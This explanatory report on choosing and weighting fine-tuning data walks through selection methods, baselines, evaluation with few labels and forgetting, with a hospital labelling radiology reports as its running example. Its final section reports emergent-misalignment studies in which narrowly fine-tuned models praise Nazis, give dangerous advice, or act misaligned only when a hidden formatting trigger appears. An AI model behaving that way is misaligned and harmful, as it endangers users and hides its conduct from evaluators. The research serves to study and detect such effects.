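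It is also unclear how much the weights contributed. Wang and colleagues credit them with part of the gain, but their comparison also changes the filter. When they kept simple ranking and only added weights, the final TydiQA score fell from 46.9 to 45.1, although the best score during training rose from 47.2 to 48.7. Much of the gain could therefore come from the filter avoiding near-copies. Nikdan and colleagues found that weights added nothing once they had selected the examples.

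Two other tests show that the weights can easily harm training. Allowing negative weights made training diverge within a few hundred steps. Without the Adam correction, adding weights lowered the final score from 47.0 to 45.7 and made results vary much more between runs.

A step took 6.5 seconds, compared with 4.1 for LESS and 5.8 for ordinary training on all the candidates. The method therefore saves no time over ordinary training, so its benefit has to come from a better model.

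### DRIVE

DRIVE, an October 2026 method by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), computes weights from a formula and uses no held-out target examples. It is therefore not a true two-level method, but it shows clearly what a prior does. Every training example already belongs to the task, and the aim is to learn that task without losing general abilities. At each training step, DRIVE works as follows:

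1. It scores each example by (1 − λ) times its loss under the current model minus λ times its loss under the pretrained model. The number λ falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the method first favours examples that the pretrained model finds easy and later those that the current model still finds hard.
2. It adds a diversity bonus for examples whose internal features are unlike those of the rest of the batch and the 128 examples before it.
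3. It sets each weight in proportion to pᵢ · exp(score/τ), where pᵢ is the prior weight, normally equal for all examples, and τ is the strength of the prior.
4. It recomputes the bonus with the new weights, repeats step 3 up to ten times, and trains on the weighted batch.

If two examples have scores of 0.5 and 1.5, the second gets 7.4 times the weight of the first when τ is 0.5, but only 1.2 times when τ is 5.

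Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics questions with worked answers. The table shows the percentage accuracy on GSM8K and the average across three general tests.

| Version | GSM8K | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.9 | 49.5 |
| DRIVE | 77.0 | 57.5 |
| DRIVE with λ = 0 throughout | 79.8 | 52.2 |
| DRIVE without the diversity bonus | 74.8 | 56.2 |
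| DRIVE without the prior | 70.6 | 54.0 |

DRIVE did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the target task, and slightly worse with two smaller models, but it limited forgetting. Removing the prior did the most damage, lowering the GSM8K score well below that of ordinary fine-tuning, probably because the weights then concentrate on a few high-scoring examples.

The scores can replace target examples only because the training data come from the target task. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between their scores and scores computed from held-out examples, but they used flower photographs, and the training and held-out examples came from the same collection. In the hospital's pool, an example could have a high loss just because it is a hard arithmetic problem, and DRIVE would give it more weight whether or not it helped the model read radiology reports.

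## Whether selected data beat a random sample

Suppose the hospital uses LESS to pick 13,500 pool examples, fine-tunes a model on them, and finds that the model labels reports better than before. The selection itself may not have helped, because a random 13,500 examples from the pool might have worked as well. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, and four baselines matter: the model before fine-tuning, a random sample of the same size, the full pool, and other uses of the same amount of computation.

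The zero-shot baseline shows whether fine-tuning helped at all, but Nayak and colleagues found that papers on data selection often omit it. The hospital should also test the model before fine-tuning with labelled reports in its prompt, since that is the easiest way to use them.

Comparing selected data with a random sample of the same size shows what the selection contributed. The comparison needs several random samples, because a single one can be unusually good or bad, and the way they are drawn also matters. In the largest pool of Ivison and colleagues, one collection supplies 71 per cent of the 5.8 million examples. They drew some random samples from the pool as it stood and others in equal parts from each source. With a smaller version of this pool, the first kind of sample led to a score of 18.4 on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, and the second kind led to 33.2. A selection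 method that scored 28 would therefore beat the first kind of sample but not the second.

A random sample can work surprisingly well. Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B, an open model, on 500 examples from a varied pool of 50,000. The model scored 47.4 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard when the examples were chosen at random, compared with 48.5 per cent when trained on the whole pool. It scored 11.5 per cent when trained on the 500 examples on which it had the highest loss.

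A comparison with training on the full pool shows whether leaving data out helped. Ivison and colleagues used their embedding method, RDS+, to select 326,000 examples, and training on them scored within 0.1 points of training on all 5.8 million.

### Counting the cost of selection

Scoring an example by its gradient takes as much computation as training on it once, because both require a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Ivison and colleagues estimate that LESS computes three gradients for every example in the pool. For a pool of 200,000 examples, that is 600,000 gradients, compared with 20,000 for training twice on 10,000 selected examples. Selection therefore takes enough computation to train on the whole pool three times.

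Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion weights to test whether data selection is worth the compute it takes. For a fixed number of training examples, LESS gave the best results. Once they counted the compute used for selection, a small embedding model and BM25, which both need much less of it, did better for models with 7 and 13 billion weights. BM25 is a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share with the target examples. LESS became worthwhile when a model with 7 billion weights was used to select data for one with 70 billion, or when about 20 target tasks shared the same gradients.

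Their cost model assumes that every method reaches the same score once it has used the whole pool. This underrates selection if some of the pool lowers the score, and in five of the nine cases that Xia and colleagues tested, training on 5 per cent of the pool beat training on all of it. However, *Chasing Random* (2024) similarly reports that selection often costs more than fine-tuning on all the data. It also reports that selection methods risk doing worse than random samples when the datasets, budgets and tests vary.

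A smaller model can score the data. Nayak and colleagues chose data for Llama-2-7B using gradients from two models about a fiftieth of its size, with 135 million weights each. The selected data matched or beat random samples on all five tasks. Data selected with a Pythia model of similar size did no better than random samples on several tasks, so the choice of small model matters. RDS+ depends less on the scoring model. Ivison and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights to select data for eight others, and the average scores ranged only from 60.5 to 63.0.

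Computation is probably the smaller problem for the hospital, which has a much greater shortage of labels than of processors. LESS would take about two days on one graphics processor for a pool of this size.

### Three representations and five selection rules

Nayak and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of selection methods. They selected 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from the pool of about 200,000 in Ivison and colleagues' smaller experiment. They represented each example by its gradients, as in LESS, by the model's hidden states, as in RDS+, or by a sentence embedding from a small separate model. The table shows which representation did best on each of their five tasks when they combined it with round-robin selection and trained Llama-2-7B.

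| Task | Target examples | Test questions | Best representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 81 | 6,511 | Gradients |
| TydiQA | 9 | 5,077 | Gradients |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 70 | 12,032 | Gradients |
| GSM8K | 8 | 1,319 | RDS+ |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 16 | 148 | RDS+, with random samples close |

They also tested whether closeness to the target examples predicts good results. For each representation, they ranked the pool by round-robin selection, split it into ten parts from nearest to farthest, and trained a model on 500 examples from each part. With gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily with distance. With the other two representations there was little pattern, and in some cases the farthest part gave the lowest loss.

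The result for gradients is partly expected, because gradient similarity estimates the effect on that loss. Test scores, a more independent check, also tended to fall with gradient distance on four of the five tasks. However, the nearest 500 examples by sentence embedding gave a better test score than the nearest 500 by gradient on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the target examples. Round-robin would choose these same examples with a budget of 500, so the overall lead of gradients must come from larger budgets or differences between runs.

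When the nearest tenth of the examples by gradient was divided into ten again, test scores hardly differed between the groups. Many subsets of the 20,000 or so nearest examples therefore seem to work about equally well, and ranking them more finely helps little.

Random samples often did worse than selected data at small budgets and caught up as the budget grew. On TydiQA and MMLU-Pro, random samples often matched or beat other selection methods. These were presumably the two based on embeddings, since gradient-based selection did best on both tasks.

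When all the methods used gradients to represent examples, round-robin did well at selecting small sets, while unbalanced optimal transport and the nearest-neighbour rule that corrects for near-copies did better at selecting large ones. The original LESS rule, which takes the highest-scoring examples, did worse than the others on three tasks, and plain nearest-neighbour selection did not stand out.

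Four newer models, with 3 to 7 billion weights, showed broadly similar patterns, though closeness predicted test scores less well for two of them. Gradients were still the best representation on most tasks. But Qwen3-4B scored lower on MMLU-Pro after fine-tuning, whichever data it trained on. Nayak and colleagues suggest that it had too little to learn from the pool, or that the test questions had leaked into its pretraining data. They left out two tests on which models score close to their ceiling, so their choice of tasks, if anything, favours fine-tuning.

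The rankings changed again with a second pool of 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection that includes more mathematics, code and precise instructions. Selecting by either kind of embedding often matched or beat selecting by gradients on BIG-Bench Hard, HumanEval and GSM8K, but gradients stayed ahead on TydiQA. No selection rule was consistently best, and random samples were competitive when more examples were selected. A hospital with a different pool could not assume that the best rule from either experiment would also be best for its data.

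### Larger pools

Ivison and colleagues asked whether selecting from a larger pool gives better results. For each of seven tests, they chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and another 10,000 from the full pool of 5.8 million, and trained Llama-2-7B on each set. The table gives the average score over the seven tests.

| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
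| Random, equal parts from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD (how little the question helps the model predict the answer) | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Large embedding model | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Small embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

RDS+ gained 4.1 points from the larger pool, mostly on GSM8K (20.9 to 33.9) and AlpacaEval (42.3 to 53.5), probably because it contained more examples that closely matched these tests. Several other methods scored lower with the larger pool. A larger pool also contains more extreme examples, so a method that selects for the wrong quality will pick worse ones. For example, the highest-loss examples in a pool of 5.8 million probably include a lot of garbled text.

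LESS needed too much computation to run on the larger pool. By the estimates above, its scoring would have taken about 870 times as much computation as the training, and even RDS+ needed about 190 times as much. When Ivison and colleagues counted the computation used for selection, RDS+ beat random sampling only for budgets of about 326,000 examples or more.

The 2.2-point lead of RDS+ over LESS in the smaller pool is weaker than it looks. Most of it comes from HumanEval, where RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS scored 19.6. That test had 148 problems, and each score comes from a single training run. Without HumanEval, the lead shrinks to about half a point, and on TydiQA LESS was 5.2 points ahead.

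The advantage over random data was also smaller on a newer model. With one training set for all seven tests, RDS+ beat the balanced random sample by 3.4 points on Llama-2-7B (50.9 against 47.5) and by 1.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B (76.1 against 74.7). The Llama 3.1 8B comparison also used a different pool and a larger budget.

Selected data can do much worse than a random sample if the target examples don't represent the tests. Ivison and colleagues also selected data using difficult chat requests instead of the tests' own examples. This worked almost as well for Llama-2-7B, which scored 50.4, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.3, more than seven points below the random sample.

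### The dispute over embeddings

Xia and colleagues found that selecting data by embeddings did worse than random selection on all three of their tests, while Ivison and colleagues found that it beat every other method. Both studies trained Llama-2-7B, so the conflict doesn't come from a difference between models, but much of it comes from the choice of tests. The next table averages the three tests that both studies used (MMLU, TydiQA and BIG-Bench Hard) separately from the other four, and uses the random samples drawn from the unaltered pool.

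| Data | Xia and colleagues, three tests | Ivison and colleagues, same three | Ivison and colleagues, other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.0 | 46.7 | 36.5 |
| Embeddings | 42.8 | 47.3 | 45.8 |
| LESS | 49.3 | 48.7 | 40.9 |

On the tests they share, the studies agree that LESS was best and that embeddings helped little or not at all. Embeddings succeeded on the other four tests: HumanEval, GSM8K, AlpacaEval and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

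The pools are part of the reason. Ivison and colleagues could draw on a collection of coding exercises for HumanEval and many model-written answers, which help on AlpacaEval. Xia and colleagues say their pool has no obvious examples of the target tasks. Embeddings can find close matches if the pool contains them, but otherwise they may select examples that are only in the same language or on the same topic. Nayak and colleagues' results with Dolci Instruct fit this explanation, since embeddings did better there on mathematics and code.

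The representation probably matters less. Xia and colleagues used the hidden state of the last token, while RDS+ averages over the whole text, and this choice made a difference of one point in the experiments of Ivison and colleagues. The selection rule may matter more. Xia and colleagues took the highest-scoring examples, while Ivison and colleagues used round-robin. Round-robin did better in the comparison by Nayak and colleagues, but that comparison used gradients. Nobody has changed one factor at a time between the two original set-ups, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

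Differences of about a point are not reliable in any of these studies. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ivison and colleagues found RDS+ 0.9 points ahead of LESS, which uses gradients, but Nayak and colleagues found gradients ahead with the same pool, model and selection rule.

The hospital's pool has no radiology reports, so it is more like Xia and colleagues' pool. Selecting by embeddings might well turn up trivia about the lungs.

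### What 40 reports can measure

These studies had thousands of test questions for most tasks, but the hospital has only 40 labelled reports. If it used all 40 for testing and its model got 30 right, the measured accuracy would be 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 60 to 86 per cent (the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works for small samples). The model might be wrong about two reports in five or about one in seven.

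Comparing two models on the same reports is more precise, because the reports that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that the model trained on selected data corrects five of the other model's mistakes and makes two new ones. If the models were equally good, each of these seven reports would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as five to two would happen 45 per cent of the time. To reach the usual 5 per cent threshold, the model trained on selected data would have to correct at least six mistakes and make no new ones, a gain of 15 percentage points. In the experiments of Xia and colleagues, LESS gained an average of 2.5 points over random selection, which is one report in 40.

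If the two models disagree on one report in ten, the hospital would need about 1,250 labelled test reports to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 2.5 points. A radiologist would take 14 to 38 hours to label them at the speeds mentioned earlier. With that many labels, the hospital would no longer be short of target examples and could train on most of them instead.

Published error bars also leave out the noise that comes from the choice of target examples. Xia and colleagues and Nayak and colleagues repeated their training with different random seeds but kept the same target examples, so their results don't show how much the selected data would change with another nine TydiQA questions. The hospital has only one set of 40 reports, and a different 40 might have led to a better or worse training set.

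### Using the same examples more than once

As mentioned earlier, Xia and colleagues used their nine TydiQA examples both to select data and to decide which of four saved versions of each model to test. Nine questions are a poor basis for choosing between versions. Suppose that one version would answer 60 per cent of new questions correctly and another 50 per cent. On nine questions, the better version scores higher 58 per cent of the time, the two tie 17 per cent of the time, and the worse one scores higher 25 per cent of the time. (This assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong and that the versions make their mistakes independently.)

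The winning score also overstates accuracy. If all four versions had a true accuracy of 55 per cent and made independent mistakes, the best of their scores on nine questions would average 72 per cent. Versions saved from the same training run share many mistakes, so the real exaggeration would be smaller. The published results aren't affected, because they come from 1,713 other questions. But a hospital with no other labelled reports might well report the inflated score.

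Using the same examples to select from the pool adds to the bias. Using the 40 reports to choose among several selection methods or to tune the learning rate also adds to it.

Most researchers choose prompts and settings using a large separate set of target examples, which a real user would not have. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) tested what happens without one. Prompts chosen using the few available examples were only slightly better than prompts chosen at random, and far worse than prompts chosen using held-out data. Tuning the settings of an established fine-tuning method on the few examples lowered performance by 2 to 10 per cent across eight tasks. Cross-validation did not solve the problem of choosing from so few examples.

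*Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) presents cross-validation more favourably. It tuned image classifiers on as few as four target examples, and performance was mostly less than 10 per cent lower than with tuning on a large set. The two papers report losses of similar size and differ mainly in how they judge them. A loss of several per cent could easily cancel the gain from selecting data.

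Another option is to reuse settings from other tasks. *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021) varied the learning rate, the number of steps and the batch size, and found that the learning rate mattered most. The same two learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.00005, were the best on every task. Someone with a new task could therefore start from one of them without using any labels.

### A sound protocol

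The hospital could test its selection method as follows:

1. Fix the learning rate, the number of training passes, the budget and the selection rule before looking at any results. If something needs tuning, tune it on a public task with plenty of labels.
2. Split the 40 reports into five groups of eight. For each group, use only the other 32 reports to select data from the pool, to write the prompt and to make any other choice. Then score the model on the eight.
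3. Score the baselines on the same reports: the untrained model with the same 32 reports in its prompt, and models trained on three random samples of the pool, each as large as the selected set.
4. Compare the models report by report, and count how many each one corrects and spoils.
5. If the decision is important, label a fresh random set of reports and test the chosen model on it once.

The second step uses each report to test a model that had no access to it. Repeating the selection for each group matters because selecting once with all 40 reports would let the test reports influence the training data. The hospital's final model can draw on all 40.

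This comparison takes little computation if the reports only guide the selection. It needs eight training runs, one for each of the five groups and one for each of the three random samples, which don't depend on the reports and so can be shared by all the groups. Ivison and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples in about half an hour on one H100 graphics processor. At that speed, eight runs on 13,500 examples each would take between five and six hours, plus the time to score the pool. If the reports were also part of the training data, the random-sample runs would have to be repeated for each group, for a total of 20 runs.

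The fresh reports give an unbiased score only the first time the hospital tests on them. If it changes its method after seeing that score and tests again on the same reports, those reports have become target examples like the other 40, and the new score will tend to be too high.

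## Effects outside the target

Fine-tuning a model on the hospital's 40 labeled radiology reports can also change how it answers questions about drug doses or writes letters to patients, because the model uses the same weights for all of these tasks. The reports contain no information about how it should do the other tasks.

Overfitting causes errors on new reports, whereas forgetting affects other tasks and can happen while the model gets better at new reports. Fine-tuning can also cause unintended generalisation, where the model carries a behaviour from the training examples into situations where it isn't wanted. In a mild case, the model might answer every question with a list of findings.

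Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, measure forgetting after T training steps as

L_old(θ_T) − L_old(θ₀)

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights and L_old is the average loss on tasks from pretraining. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on questions about 200 invented authors. Accuracy on held-out questions about the authors rose from 53.5 to 83.5 per cent, so the model had not simply overfitted. But its accuracy on MMLU fell by 19.6 points, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell by 9.4.

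### Counting what a model forgets

A test average can hide forgetting, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's answers question by question before and after post-training. If 12 per cent of the questions on a four-option test go from right to wrong and 10 per cent go from wrong to right, accuracy falls only two points, for example from 80 to 78 per cent, but the model has lost up to 12 per cent of the answers.

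Some of those losses are questions that the model guessed correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options, so a model with accuracy A guesses a share (1 − A)/(k − 1) of the questions correctly. They multiply this share by the error rate after training and subtract the result from the measured loss. In the example, the model guessed 6.7 per cent of the answers correctly before training, and 22 per cent of that is 1.5 points, which leaves 10.5 per cent forgotten. This correction is probably too small. If the model is still guessing on those questions, it will get three-quarters of them wrong, and the correction should be 5 points.

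The count also includes changes in answer format. Some models trained on large sets of programming problems seemed to forget a lot, but their knowledge may have been intact. They had started to answer with a number where the test required a letter, or to put the answer inside Python code.

### Steps, examples and the size of the loss

Harmon and colleagues compared models before and after almost 30 training runs of the kinds developers commonly use. Instruction-tuned models forgot little when they trained for a few passes on a small set of worked solutions, and larger models forgot less. Results for large training sets varied, and models trained on a broad mixture did better than models trained only on code.

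Forgetting can also be almost total. Liu and colleagues, who developed DRIVE, fine-tuned a small image classifier on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset it was pretrained on, fell from 69.8 to 3.3 per cent.

Prashant and colleagues prove a bound on how much one training step can raise the old loss:

rise in L_old ≤ C₁·η·√L + C₂·η²·L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. When η is small, the first term dominates. At a fixed learning rate, a batch with a loss of 4 can then do 20 times as much damage as one with a loss of 0.01, so most of the risk comes early, while the examples are still unfamiliar. Overfitting tends to come later, when the model has little left to learn from the examples except their quirks.

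The bound on total damage grows with the number of steps. If the hospital trains on its 40 reports in batches of eight, ten passes take 50 steps, whereas one pass over 13,500 pool examples takes about 1,700. But the proof covers only plain gradient steps. Adam enlarges steps when gradients are small, as they are once the model has memorised the 40 reports, so a long run could do more damage than the bound implies.

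*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes earlier evidence that prolonged pretraining increases forgetting during fine-tuning. One possible reason is that, when the number of weights is fixed, fine-tuning can erase more from a model that already fits its pretraining data closely.

### General data as an anchor

General data can improve performance on a narrow target, and it can also preserve what the model could already do. The training objective can be the same weighted loss for both purposes, but to preserve existing abilities, the practitioner also checks the weight on the general data against tests of general ability. The best examples may also differ, because LESS selects those whose gradients resemble the target's, whereas data meant to preserve abilities has to cover the ones worth keeping, such as writing letters.

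The classic version is replay, which mixes data from the old tasks into the new training. *MSSR* (2026) explains that replay suits large models because it changes only the data, so it works easily with LoRA. Many rival methods have to estimate which of billions of weights matter for the old tasks. However, most developers don't publish their pretraining data. As a substitute, *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) describes training on specialised and general data together, which the hospital could do with its pool.

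*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) instead generates the replay data with the model itself. When a model samples text from its own distribution, the expected gradient of the loss on that text is exactly zero at the starting weights, because no other distribution predicts the samples better. On average, the samples have no effect until training on the target moves the weights, and then they pull the model back towards its original behaviour.

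If the hospital uses LoRA, it can also keep the adapter separate and switch it off for every task except labelling reports. Forgetting would then matter only when labelling a report needs the model's general abilities, such as when the report quotes a letter in another language.

### Upweighting easy examples

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, propose an anchor that needs no general data. Their method, FLOW, gives more weight to the target examples that the pretrained model already finds easy:

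1. Compute the pretrained model's loss ℓᵢ on every training example.
2. Set τ to the median of these losses.
3. Give example i the weight e^(−ℓᵢ/τ), and keep the weights fixed.
4. Fine-tune on the weighted loss.

An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, one with half the median loss gets 0.61, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05. Examples with high loss usually have large gradients, so giving them less weight keeps the model closer to its pretrained state. The weighting formula comes from minimising the weighted average of the losses plus a penalty for concentrating the weight on a few examples.

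Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 395,000 mathematics questions with worked answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with GSM8K as the target.

| Version | Common sense | MMLU | Programming | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.2 | 49.6 | 28.4 | 24.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.1 | 45.6 | 16.8 | 63.4 |
| Penalty on distance from the original weights | 57.0 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 62.9 |
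| FLOW | 57.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 | 62.6 |

FLOW lowered the target score by 0.8 points and prevented most of the forgetting. With Llama 3.2 3B, it lowered the target score by 1.4 points, and the programming score fell by 2 points instead of 20. The older method of penalising distance from the original weights did nearly as well on both models. For image classifiers, FLOW lowered the target score by about 5 points.

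The method has a weakness if the hard examples contain what the model needs to learn. Prashant and colleagues tested FLOW on the questions about invented authors, where every name and fact is new. The table shows accuracy on the target and the average change, in points, over four general tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, target | General tests | Llama-3-8B, target | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
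| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FLOW | 77.5 | −8.0 | 76.0 | −12.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

FLOW learned less than ordinary fine-tuning, and on Llama it also forgot more. Prashant and colleagues' own method, FINCH, keeps all examples at full weight and makes the learning rate proportional to 1/√L, where L is the batch's loss. A batch with a loss of 4 therefore gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. This scaling keeps the main term of their bound constant. FINCH needs a search for the best base learning rate, which is difficult with 40 reports.

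FLOW could be a poor choice for the hospital. The pretrained model probably has its highest loss on the reports that follow the hospital's own rule on "cannot be excluded", so FLOW would reduce the weight of the examples that teach that rule.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. On questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this broad change after narrow training "emergent misalignment."

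Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average. Fine-tuning on the correct answers did not cause it. The effect also appeared in a version of the model with no safety training.

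The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a November 2026 paper, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination, with 3,202 test items, and left out those in the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

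(r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A rise from 10 to 55 per cent counts as a shift of 0.5 because it is half of the possible increase. The average shift across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. For 12 of the datasets, models were also trained on the same prompts with good answers, and these hardly shifted.

Part of Ministral's shift may be general damage, because it also lost 6.7 points on ability tests and many more of its answers became incoherent. Qwen's result may come from its unusual architecture, because LoRA changed the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination had only one training run.

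All these datasets had thousands of examples, but a few dozen can be enough to cause a change. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reuses an earlier dataset of 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. These questions all included the same unusual formatting instruction, and the training set also contained 3,000 ordinary examples. After training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a prompt contained that instruction. With the instruction, it claimed to be Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers to a question about its name, and 11 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

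The hospital's labels are correct, so the controls suggest that its risk from this effect is low. Ordinary data may not be completely safe, though. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps on harmless human-written data. Small fine-tuning sets, even harmless ones, can also weaken a model's safety training.

### Rival explanations

One explanation is that fine-tuning again selects an existing behaviour, by strengthening a character the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining text contains villains and cynics as well as helpful experts. Strengthening a villainous character makes insecure code more probable, which lowers the training loss, but it also makes bad advice about money and health more probable.

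Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into many features, each active on only a few texts. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned open models by strengthening single features. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds the character's direction in a model before any misaligned training, which is evidence that training did not create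 it.

These experiments show that such features can cause misconduct, but they don't explain why training strengthens a broad character when a narrow habit of writing insecure code would fit the data equally well. A second explanation is that gradient descent reaches the broad solution more easily. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a narrow solution with a similar training loss and better general conduct, and found no strong example. This supports the second explanation only weakly, since other methods might find one. The two explanations are also compatible, because a character the model already has could make the broad solution easy to reach.

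A third account concerns the intention that the examples imply. Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. The broad misalignment disappeared from the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues then added a similar note about a class to general questions, and 7.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent of GPT-4o's. The stated purpose therefore matters, but in GPT-4.1 it partly hid the misalignment.

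Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody can yet test these accounts against one another, because each is based on different data, models and training methods. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether either the misalignment or its quick reversal is robust, using experiments that alternate training on good and bad financial advice.

### Whether ordinary data reduce the effect

Mixing good data into the training set reduces misalignment on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when three-quarters of the examples were bad. Training afterwards on secure code, for about 35 steps of four examples each, cut the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1 per cent, and the same number of steps on correct health advice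 cut it to 0.5 per cent.

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing ordinary data into the training set can hide misalignment. They trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked general questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as Python text. The instruction made the prompt resemble the training data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, with results for the added instruction in the last column.

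| Model | Share of insecure code | Plain questions | Questions with the Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

The good conversations probably taught the models how to behave in conversations but left their behaviour tied to code largely unchanged. Mixing in good data of the same kind as the bad data did not prevent misalignment in related contexts either. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, of which 20 per cent were poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to plain questions, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

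Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code was more effective, reducing misaligned answers in the Python format to 0.41 per cent. That was still about ten times the rate for plain questions.

The hospital should therefore ask its model general questions both plainly and in the format of its radiology reports, and compare the answers with the pretrained model's. A standard test of general ability would not reveal a change that appears only in the report format.
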